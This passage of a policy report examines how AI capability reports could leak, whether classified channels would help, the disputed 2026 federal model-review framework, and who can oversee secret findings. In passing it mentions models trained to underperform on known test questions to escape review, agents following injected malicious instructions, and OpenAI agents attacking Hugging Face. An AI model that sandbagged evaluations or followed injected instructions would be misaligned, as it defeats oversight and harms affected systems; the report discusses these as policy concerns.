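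The damage from the attack on the federal courts' electronic filing system is much less clear. In August 2025 the courts announced that they were strengthening protections for sensitive documents after "recent escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature". *The New York Times* reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible. The courts did not disclose how many documents were taken, and officials feared that the hackers had learned the names of confidential informants. In 2021, after an earlier breach, the courts had begun accepting their most sensitive filings only on paper or on a secure device. A developer that sends its safety evidence to a federal judge under seal may therefore be putting it in a system that foreign spies have reason to attack. Bonta's case against OpenAI is in a state court, which uses a different system.

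These cases show that breaches happen, but not how often, because agencies rarely announce the attacks they stop. A report can also get out through the developer's own copy. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

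### Which parts would get out, and how

Nobody has published figures on how often AI capability reports get out. The entries in the table are reasoned guesses, based on applying the rules and cases above to the invented report.

| Route | What the public would probably learn | What a smaller group might read | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subpoena to the agency | A, if a party files it in open court | Everything the agency holds, which at Cal OES may be only A | Official-information privilege; federal agencies' own rules |
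| Discovery from the developer | A, overall scores from B, and the outline of E | C, the rest of B and E, and perhaps D | Trade secret privilege, protective orders and sealing |
| Legislature's demand | A, and whatever members raise at a hearing | Any part the committee insists on | Delay and executive privilege |
| Enforcement complaint | A, and E in general terms | The developer's answers, in the investigators' files | The developer's reluctance to give details |
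| Leak by an insider | A and evidence of ignored warnings in E | Any part the insider can copy | Fear of dismissal or prosecution |
| Break-in | Possibly nothing for months | D, E and F, in the hands of thieves | The security of the weakest copy |

The threshold statement (A) is the most likely to become public, most probably through an enforcement complaint or a trial. Lawyers want it because it proves knowledge, and a judge would have little reason to seal it. Overall scores (B) could become public the same way, though lawyers have less need for them in a complaint. The public would probably learn of weaknesses (E) only in general terms, as in the complaint against OpenAI.

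A break-in is the greatest danger for the transcripts (D), the full test methods (C) and the details of any unfixed weaknesses. A thief could take them from the developer or from a government tester such as CAISI, and might never reveal the theft. The training methods (F) are most exposed at the developer, since California's filings don't require them. A tester's archive of transcripts from many companies would be a very good target, unlike Cal OES's short summaries.

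## Would a secure or classified channel be better?

A government tester's archive of transcripts needs much stronger protection than the two-paragraph summaries that developers can file with Cal OES. A *secure channel* is a protected route for reports, open only to named or authorised officials. The government formally restricts *classified information*, on national security grounds, to people with a need to know and a clearance. Getting a clearance requires a background check. Classifying the whole invented bioweapons report would make it harder to steal, but would keep it from many people who could act on it.

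### Four levels of protection

| Level | Staff | Buildings and equipment | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Encrypted portal | Named officials with a need to know, and someone who checks the access logs | Ordinary offices and an encrypted website | A rule that limits access, which California already has |
| 2. Controlled unclassified information | Trained officials with a lawful government purpose, but no clearances | Locked rooms or cabinets, and computers that meet federal security standards | A 2010 executive order, plus a law, regulation or government-wide policy that calls for protecting that kind of information |
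| 3. Channel with a withholding statute | As for level 2, plus lawyers who handle requests | As for level 2 | An act of Congress that bars release |
| 4. Classification | Cleared officials and cleared company staff | Approved safes or secure rooms, and separate computer networks | The 2009 executive order on classification |

Federal agencies use controlled unclassified handling for material such as flaws in their own computer systems. The label governs how staff store and share a document, but doesn't exempt it from FOIA. A withholding statute would exempt it, but wouldn't protect it from hackers. In 2024, an intruder at CISA could have reached chemical plants' security plans that were already legally protected from public release.

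Classification is the most burdensome option. A company that wants to keep classified documents needs a government sponsor, cleared senior managers and a review of its foreign ownership. Normally only US citizens can get a clearance, but AI developers employ many researchers from abroad. Background checks for the highest clearance often take more than six months. Computers that handle classified material must also meet special rules. A June 2026 memorandum puts the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of their cybersecurity, according to Akin's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

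The federal government already combines these levels. In the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, under terms on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. The order classifies the measuring process, but not the models or the developers' own findings about them.

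### What officials may classify

President Obama's order on classification, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), is still in force. An official with the power to classify information must find that it meets four conditions:

- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- It concerns one of eight subjects, which include weapons of mass destruction, science related to national security, and weaknesses in important systems.
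- Its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security.
- The official can identify or describe that damage.

Officials label information Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Under the order, they may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, or if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. The order also provides that "no information may remain classified indefinitely", as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* notes.

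A developer's own report may fail the first condition. If the developer in the invented case tested its own model, on its own computers and at its own expense, the government neither owned nor produced the results. Officials could argue that they control the copy they received, but the order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated this information. President Carter's 1978 order explicitly barred officials from classifying private research that revealed no classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The present order omits that provision, which gives officials slightly more room to argue.

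Even if CAISI managed to classify its copy, the developer would still have the original. The developer's staff would not have signed a secrecy agreement with the government, so they could probably store and discuss the report as before.

If the developer cooperates, the government can make at least some test results eligible for classification. It could pay for the test, so that the developer produced the results on the government's behalf. CAISI could run its own test and classify the transcripts and scores its staff produced. Officials could also give cleared company staff secret information to use in a test, and any part of the report that revealed that information would then be classified too.

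### Nuclear weapons and secret patents

The rule about ownership doesn't apply to nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, *Restricted Data* includes all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, or on producing the nuclear material for them, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because nobody has to decide to classify it. Read literally, the law restricts a model's answer about weapon design as soon as the model generates it, even if the model pieced it together from public sources.

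Courts have barely tested how far this law binds private citizens. The government relied on it in the 1979 case against *The Progressive*, but no appeals court ruled. No equivalent US law makes biological or hacking information secret from the moment it is created, so the transcripts (D) in the invented report would not be Restricted Data.

Patent law contains another exception. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency finds that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government had no part in it. Each order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. Slightly more than 6,000 orders were in effect in September 2022, up from about 5,000 fifteen years earlier, according to figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists.

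These orders would rarely affect a capability report, because they apply only when someone seeks a patent. A developer that protects its training methods (F) as trade secrets has no reason to file an application that describes them.

### Testing models for nuclear risk

A developer may want to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but its staff generally can't see the correct answers because they are Restricted Data. In the system card for its o3-mini model, published in early 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that testing without classified information or Restricted Data had limited what it could assess. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require work with the Department of Energy.

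Anthropic arranged such work in 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains US nuclear weapons. NNSA experts tested Claude models in a Top Secret setting, where they could use knowledge that the company's own testers lacked. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the company does not publish the results and receives only high-level measurements and guidance from the agency. Anthropic therefore doesn't learn exactly what its model got right.

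NNSA and Anthropic then built a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying questions from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy, at a level of secrecy that let it share the list with Anthropic's technical staff. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a preliminary test on several hundred artificial prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of the weapons questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic had generated the prompts itself, so a determined user might be harder to catch. Still, the list let the company improve its safeguards without holding the secrets behind it.

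### Would developers report more candidly?

Secrecy may encourage developers to include findings they would otherwise leave out. Jay Clayton, the head of the federal AI task force, told an interviewer in October 2026 that talks between companies and government had to be "candid and comprehensive", according to MeriTalk. A classified channel would also let officials share intelligence with a developer. If they told it that a particular group was trying to obtain a pathogen, for example, the developer could test for that danger.

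A classified channel also lets fewer people see the most hazardous pages, though it can still leak. In 2022 and 2023, Jack Teixeira, an airman with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine in an online chat group.

Aviation provides the best-known evidence on confidential reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses to NASA through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, waives penalties for many accidental violations if the person reported them within ten days. The FAA began the scheme in 1975 but handed the reports to NASA a year later, because people were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

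That total doesn't show how much of the reporting was due to confidentiality. The scheme also offers protection from penalties, and reports go to a body with no power to punish. It protects individuals, whereas an AI developer is a company with lawyers, investors and a product to sell. NASA publishes many of the reports in a searchable database after removing the names, so its experience is better evidence for a confidential channel than for a classified one.

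The evidence on companies is less encouraging. By January 2006, the Department of Homeland Security had received only about 290 submissions under the 2002 law on critical infrastructure information, according to the Government Accountability Office. Companies were unsure what the department wanted and whether it would keep the information safe. A 2015 law protected companies that shared technical signs of hacking, but participation in the department's automated sharing system fell from 304 organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to a 2024 report by its inspector general. These programmes collected different information from what an AI capability report would contain, but in both cases legal protection was not enough to keep companies reporting.

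Anthropic's private disclosures to METR suggest that confidentiality can help, but METR had no power to punish the company. A developer might be less frank with officials who could delay its next model, even through a classified channel.

### Who would be shut out

Many of the people who would need to act on a report have no clearance. A governor can read classified information without a background check, but the governor's staff need clearances, which a federal agency has to sponsor. Cal OES works with federal agencies on terrorism and probably has some cleared staff, but they may not include anyone who can judge a report on biology. Most university scientists have no clearance either, so officials would have fewer experts to ask whether a model's answer was correct.

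Classification would also delay warnings. The White House order of June 2026 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities defend themselves, and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. Few rural hospitals employ anyone with a clearance, and volunteers in several countries maintain some of the software that hospitals use. Before either group could respond to a classified finding, someone would have to write an unclassified version and someone else would have to approve it. Agency heads can release classified information to uncleared people in response to an imminent threat to life, but they have to recognise the threat first.

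In 2016 US officials tried to warn the states about Russian attempts to hack their election systems. State election officials generally had no clearances, so the alerts left out the secret explanation for the warning. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the alerts contained technical details that computer staff could use, but gave states no clear reason to take this threat more seriously than any other. Some alerts also went to the wrong people.

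Allies can also lose access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. Mint, citing Politico, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

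Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the Institute. The Institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, Kelly reported. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so they had not lost access to every American model.

The policy lasted only a few weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the Institute would be able to test models before release. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before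 Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

The American request had a reasonable purpose, since a head start gives agencies time to fix flaws that a model could exploit. But British hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, and the delay left British testers less time to find the same flaws.

The White House kept the models from Britain with a request, and nobody has reported that it classified anything to do so. Classification could make such limits harder to reverse, because an agency would have to approve each release to a foreign government. It wouldn't necessarily exclude Britain, since the US and Britain routinely share classified intelligence and a 1958 treaty lets them exchange nuclear weapons data. The EU's AI Office might lose more, since each newly classified finding could leave another gap in the Model Reports it receives.

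### How much officials overclassify

US officials have long admitted that they classify too much. In August 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classification decisions were excessive. J. William Leonard, who then ran the office that oversees classification, thought the share was higher. These were estimates by experienced officials, not counts.

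An appeals panel of officials from several agencies offers firmer evidence. Since 1996 it has declassified more text in well over half of the documents it has ruled on. But people tend to appeal the refusals they find hardest to believe, and many of the documents were decades old, so the panel's record doesn't show how often officials misclassify new documents.

The Obama administration acknowledged "the problem of over-classification" in the White House's *21st Century Government*, and created a National Declassification Center to speed up releases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, the centre inherited a backlog of more than 400 million pages that were at least 25 years old. The backlog is evidence of slow release, which is a different problem from unnecessary classification. Slow release may matter just as much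 for AI, because a finding about a 2026 model will be of little use by 2051.

Much of this evidence is more than a decade old, and none of it concerns AI, but the incentives have not changed. An official may lose her job for releasing a dangerous detail but rarely suffers for classifying a harmless sentence. If the threshold statement (A) were in the same file as the transcripts (D), a cautious official would probably classify both.

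### Splitting the report

US agencies have published a warning while withholding the discoveries behind it. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It also listed encryption methods to remove, but didn't claim that anyone had broken them.

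Defenders could therefore start work without attackers learning the method. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other companies publicly supported the advice. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed but could not yet give "all the details", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. So at least one company learned more than the public did. The agencies have not said whether they classified any details.

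It was also unclear whether the warning concerned theoretical weaknesses in one type of encryption, which Anthropic had just published after showing them to outside cryptographers and the government. A US official then clarified that it concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The agencies could have said this in the warning without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

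The invented bioweapons report could be split more precisely, with each part at the lowest level that protects it.

| Part | Level | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: threshold statement | Public, or the encrypted portal while the model is unreleased | It barely helps an attacker |
| B: scores | Public for totals; controlled unclassified handling for the breakdown by task | State officials and outside scientists can use the breakdown without clearances |
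| C: test design and elicitation | Controlled handling for the outline; a withholding statute for the details | Other developers and allied testers may need the methods |
| D: transcripts | Classification if the government produced them; otherwise a withholding statute | Only specialist reviewers need the answers |
| E: weaknesses | A withholding statute until the developer fixes them | People who can help with repairs need to know quickly |
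| F: training methods | A withholding statute, or no government copy | Officials can inspect the methods at the developer's offices |

If officials added secret intelligence to any part, they would have to classify the passages that revealed it. In a nuclear report, much of parts C and D would probably be Restricted Data.

If the government classified the whole report, Cal OES could not tell an uncleared biologist that the model had crossed a threshold. If it classified only the transcripts and any added intelligence, the biologist could read the scores and the outline of the tests. Companies that make DNA to order could get a warning to check certain orders more carefully, without seeing the model's answers. British testers could repeat the test with their own questions. The government would also need fewer cleared reviewers and secure rooms.

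The classification order already favours this approach. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified and, if those portions are small, put them in a separate annex whenever practicable. They still have to check the unclassified parts together, because several harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. For example, a task-by-task score and a warning about particular DNA orders might together identify the pathogen.

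The main obstacle is that Congress has not passed a withholding statute that would clearly protect a voluntary bioweapons report to CAISI. Until it does, CAISI could read the developer's transcripts on the developer's own computers without copying them, run its own tests, and classify only the dangerous results.

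## What does secrecy cost the public, and who can check in its place?

If CAISI classified only its most dangerous results, it could publish the others, as it once did. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions inserted into their work. A company choosing a model could use that figure, but an attacker would learn little from it. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, credits this report to *The Wall Street Journal*, which cited several people familiar with the matter.

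The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. The comparison is imperfect because some AI test results, unlike crash ratings, could help an attacker.

### The case for publicity, and the security reply

People who bear a risk have a claim to know about it, since they never agreed to it and someone else profits from it. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress required many American plants to publicly report the toxic chemicals they release. A model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon endangers far more people than a chemical plant, and most of them have no dealings with its developer.

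A security official could answer that people who live near a chemical plant can plan an escape route, but the public can do little about a model's knowledge of virology. Congress accepted a similar argument in 1999, when it restricted the release of chemical plants' worst-case accident scenarios after the FBI warned against putting them online. The government then opened reading rooms where people could study the scenarios and take notes but not photocopy them. The official's argument justifies withholding details, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a general statement that a model has crossed a danger threshold, because citizens can use that statement when they vote or decide whether to support a new law.

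Publicity also lets outsiders catch mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent could make a serious mistake along the way and still pass. If officials relied on a secret test with this flaw, they could go on trusting its results for years.

The reply on security grounds is stronger here, because a few trusted outsiders can find errors without anything becoming public. METR was working under a non-disclosure agreement when it found that Anthropic had misreported an internal survey. But Anthropic chose METR and decided how much to show it. Publishing the outline of a test would let researchers look for mistakes without first being chosen by the developer or the government.

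Some evidence also suggests that companies behave better when the public is watching. In 2008 the economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found that larger water utilities in Massachusetts broke drinking-water rules 30% to 44% less often because they had to mail customers a yearly report. Other evidence for disclosure has held up less well. A famous study credited hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants with a 20% fall in hospital stays for food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and two co-authors found in 2019 that the result disappeared with better data and methods.

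A regulator that reads everything in private could in theory put the same pressure on companies as publication does, without giving them a reason to write vaguer reports, but only if it has power over them. CAISI can't fine a developer or stop a release, so a developer that ignores its findings risks little apart from its reputation, which private findings don't affect.

A government can ignore a warning that nobody else has seen. Between 2000 and 2008 the financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly told the SEC that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. The agency's staff never properly checked his claims, and Madoff's customers lost billions of dollars. Publicity might not have saved them, since the magazine *Barron's* had questioned Madoff's returns in 2001. But if Markopolos's detailed analysis had been public, investors could have judged it, and the SEC would have had to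 explain why it disagreed.

Officials could reply that Congress, inspectors and auditors can catch this kind of neglect without publishing anything. The main question about the secrecy the federal government adopted in 2026 is whether those overseers can do so.

### From an executive order to an unpublished framework

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Mondaq. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Mondaq suggests that companies might find it hard to refuse, because staying out could bring national security scrutiny and harm their reputations.

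The order gave officials 60 days to develop a process for measuring which models count as "covered" and a voluntary framework for reviewing them. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, later pointed out in its court *Complaint* (2026) that the order classified only the measuring process.

While officials were writing the framework, the government was deciding who could use some models. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. According to the complaint, the office used a power that nobody had used before to control access to an AI model. Government agencies chose, but did not name, a group of "trusted partners" who regained access to Mythos 5 first. The office lifted its controls on both models on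 30 June. OpenAI also agreed to limit new models to government-vetted partners.

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The official added that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that officials discussed it the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. So the developers whose models the government would review had seen the framework, while smaller companies and most of Congress had not.

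Some of the framework's contents leaked. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarises reporting by Axios, whose sources had heard about White House meetings on it. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either term, and excludes models that anyone can download. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone's access and restrict its own employees. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

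The administration says it is keeping the framework secret for national security reasons and because the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House considers some secrecy about testing legitimate because national security tests could contain classified information.

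Its critics come from both parties. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, wrote that the public and AI companies "need clear rules, not constantly changing dictates from the White House", according to Fortune (2026). She was mainly worried about competitiveness. Senate Democrats argued that the uncertainty was pushing American companies towards cheaper Chinese AI.

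On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology sent the president a letter from 28 organisations, including the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. The organisations accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions of the framework, but wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They warned that sharing rules only with the largest companies could entrench their position. Semafor reported that pressure for release had grown since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the company released Astra.

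### The lawsuit and the refusal

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed FOIA requests with four agencies for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the law the government was relying on. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the June order called for.

Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported a backlog of 144 requests for the quarter that ended in June, although it had received only 13 new ones and processed 110. The office probably was short of staff, but the main document requested was seven pages long, and officials had recently shown it to several companies.

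Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order an answer by the end of the month. It argued that the records would soon lose their value, since a new model might go through the review every few weeks. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) also argues for publication on political grounds, saying that the administration has a record of playing companies off against each other, so the public shouldn't have to trust it to apply hidden rules fairly.

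The two sides reached an agreement in September, and on 30 October the government refused to release the key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came "despite" the agreement. If the agreement only narrowed the request and set a date for an answer, the refusal did not break it.

*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, describes the refusal letter and its *Vaughn index*, a list that explains why an agency is withholding each record. The government found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and released none. It claimed it could not separate out any part to release.

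| Record | Pages | What the public would learn from it | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | How officials review models | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | What legal authority officials discussed | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers, June to September | 46 | Who gets early access to a covered model | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government cited Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". In August, however, an official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified the document later. It would also be odd for officials to send classified messages to AI developers, unless the recipients had clearances and suitable computers. The government may have good explanations, but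 the index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, doesn't include them.

The government's claim under Exemption 3 looks weaker. It relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical signs of hacking and defensive measures that companies share with the government. But officials wrote the framework themselves, and a list of trusted partners isn't obviously a sign of hacking or a defensive measure.

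Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, fits better. The government explained that it had derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. Companies usually keep such lists private, so the names could qualify. If officials wrote the criteria for choosing partners, the exemption would not cover those criteria.

Under Exemption 5, the government claimed the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. The draft order may well contain legal advice. But the framework was finished, so the deliberation privilege fits it poorly. The privilege for presidential communications is more promising because it can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that claim for an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had signed. Officials had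 circulated the directive widely as policy, and the judge objected to government by "secret law". Protect Democracy could make the same argument about the framework, which officials have shown to companies, although the government could answer that a voluntary framework isn't law.

As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. The midterm elections may matter sooner than the lawsuit. Law Street Media's *Who Doesn't Like Stephen Miller?* reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and are preparing to investigate the administration. They will chair the committees from January, and a committee can demand records that FOIA exempts from disclosure.

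### A dangerous finding, a company's secret and the government's rules

The records in this dispute differ from a capability report, which can contain hazardous findings, such as a transcript that explains how to make a toxin, and trade secrets, such as a developer's training method. The framework contains the rules the government uses to judge models, and most of the reasons for hiding such findings and secrets don't apply to rules.

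Security justifies hiding some of the information officials use. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train its model to do badly on them and escape review. A thief could use details of where a developer keeps an unreleased model, or a list of the organisations that have early copies.

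None of this explains why the public can't know how long a review lasts, which agency makes the final decision, what would disqualify a trusted partner, or whether a company can appeal. Foreign spies would gain little from the answers. The large developers would have the strongest motive to exploit gaps in the rules, and they have already seen the framework, so keeping it from everyone else doesn't stop them.

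Commercial secrecy gives even less support for withholding the review procedure or the criteria for trusted partners. Developers have good reason to want protection for the models they submit, and a law firm's note, Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, describes the order's safeguards as critical for developers. But publishing a review procedure wouldn't reveal how a company built its model. The government could also publish the criteria for trusted partners without naming a developer's customers.

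The argument that the framework is still changing would justify withholding it for some weeks while officials corrected it, but not indefinitely, since agencies regularly revise published rules and can date each version. Secrecy also makes changes harder to follow. The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, whose developers would then have to prepare for rules they had never seen.

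Officials' one better argument is that companies might refuse to join a voluntary programme if its terms were public. Some might worry that customers would see the restrictions on staff access as a sign of danger. But CBS News reported that Altman himself announced OpenAI's participation and called the review of Astra "productive", so at least one large developer doesn't seem to mind publicity.

Hidden rules also make it harder to learn from accidents. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on defences still can't find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure. Publishing a list of the kinds of failure the review covers would let them find out without revealing the test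 questions.

### Closed briefings and inspectors

If the public can't read a report, someone else has to check the company and the officials who receive it. Members of Congress are the obvious candidates, because they can change the law and cut an agency's budget. They could hear about a dangerous finding in a closed briefing, but Hickok notes that the June order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

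A briefing also leaves members dependent on the officials they are supposed to check. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller received a secret briefing on a warrantless surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate it because he was not allowed to consult his staff or lawyers. The public learned of the programme more than two years later from *The New York Times*. A legislator briefed on virology would be in a similar position unless she could bring a scientist.

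Inspectors general are officials inside federal agencies who investigate waste and misconduct. They can usually read everything their agency holds, and they report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can also tell the public how well a confidential programme is working without revealing the information it receives. In 2024, for example, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that far fewer organisations were sharing signs of hacking.

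The Commerce Department's inspector general could investigate whether anyone had altered CAISI's findings. The NSA also has an inspector general, but the White House does not, so none oversees the office that was responsible for the framework. An inspector general's review may also come too late. The SEC's inspector general published a thorough account of how the agency had missed Madoff's fraud, but only after the fraud had collapsed.

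Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the eight who had sued. The Government Accountability Office is harder for a president to control because it works for Congress. The June order gives it no role, as Hickok points out, but it can audit most federal programmes if Congress asks.

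### Evaluators bound to secrecy

Inspectors general and congressional auditors mainly examine the government. Checking a developer's evidence requires people who understand AI, and many of them work for independent evaluators. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted such independent checks, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

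An evaluator who works inside a company signs a confidentiality agreement, so she might learn of a serious danger and be unable to tell anyone outside. Illinois's auditors will have a firmer legal position than volunteers, but the developer will still choose and pay the auditors.

Financial auditing offers a partial solution. An auditor keeps a company's ledgers confidential but publishes a short opinion on whether the accounts are fair. An AI evaluator's contract could similarly guarantee her right to publish a few sentences stating whether she saw everything she asked for and whether she agreed with the company's conclusion. The company could check these sentences for hazardous details but could not change her verdict. A company that wanted a favourable opinion could still look for a lenient evaluator.

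Government testers have no paying client, but they have other weaknesses. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that studies technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also being encouraged to hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government tester can compare models from several developers using the same test, though the public gets little from that comparison if CAISI can't publish it.

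### Release on a fixed date

Another substitute is to keep a report secret but set its release date in advance. Officials who know that the public will eventually read a warning have a reason to act on it, and they can't quietly decide later that the record is too embarrassing to publish.

Some software security researchers tell the public that a flaw exists before they publish its details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since July 2025 it has also announced which product has a flaw, without describing it, within about a week of reporting it to the maker. Holding back the details gives the maker time to fix the flaw before attackers can read about it.

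A fixed release date suits details of a weakness in a developer's safeguards, which the developer can repair, but not instructions for making a pathogen, which could be just as dangerous years later. Someone would therefore need the power to postpone the release of particular pages, and officials could abuse that power. A date far in the future would avoid some of these problems but would do little to help voters judge how the present government is handling a new model.

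### What employees may disclose, and to whom

Employees may know about a danger before any inspector or evaluator does. Under California's AI law, an employer can't punish "covered employees", the staff responsible for these risks, for certain disclosures, or use a contract to prevent them. The law lists the people whom they can tell:

- the state's attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a manager with authority over them;
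- another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the AI law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She doesn't have to prove either. If she sues over retaliation and shows that her disclosure contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action even without the disclosure.

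The list omits the press, evaluators, other companies and the public. An employee who gave a journalist the threshold statement (A) from the invented bioweapons report could lose her job, and the company could sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The AI law wouldn't protect her even if the statement was true and the danger was serious.

Some gaps are less obvious. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties might not be a covered employee, and neither might a contractor who tests them. The list also omits Cal OES, the agency that receives developers' reports. California's general whistleblower law fills some of these gaps by protecting any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of the law, but it might not help someone who reported a danger that broke no law. The AI law doesn't define "federal authority", so an employee who wrote to a member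 of Congress couldn't be sure that it covered her.

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They have to update the employee every month on any investigation, and tell their directors and officers about the reports at least every quarter. Internal reporting could fix a problem quickly if senior managers hadn't heard about it, but would do less good if they had already decided to accept the risk.

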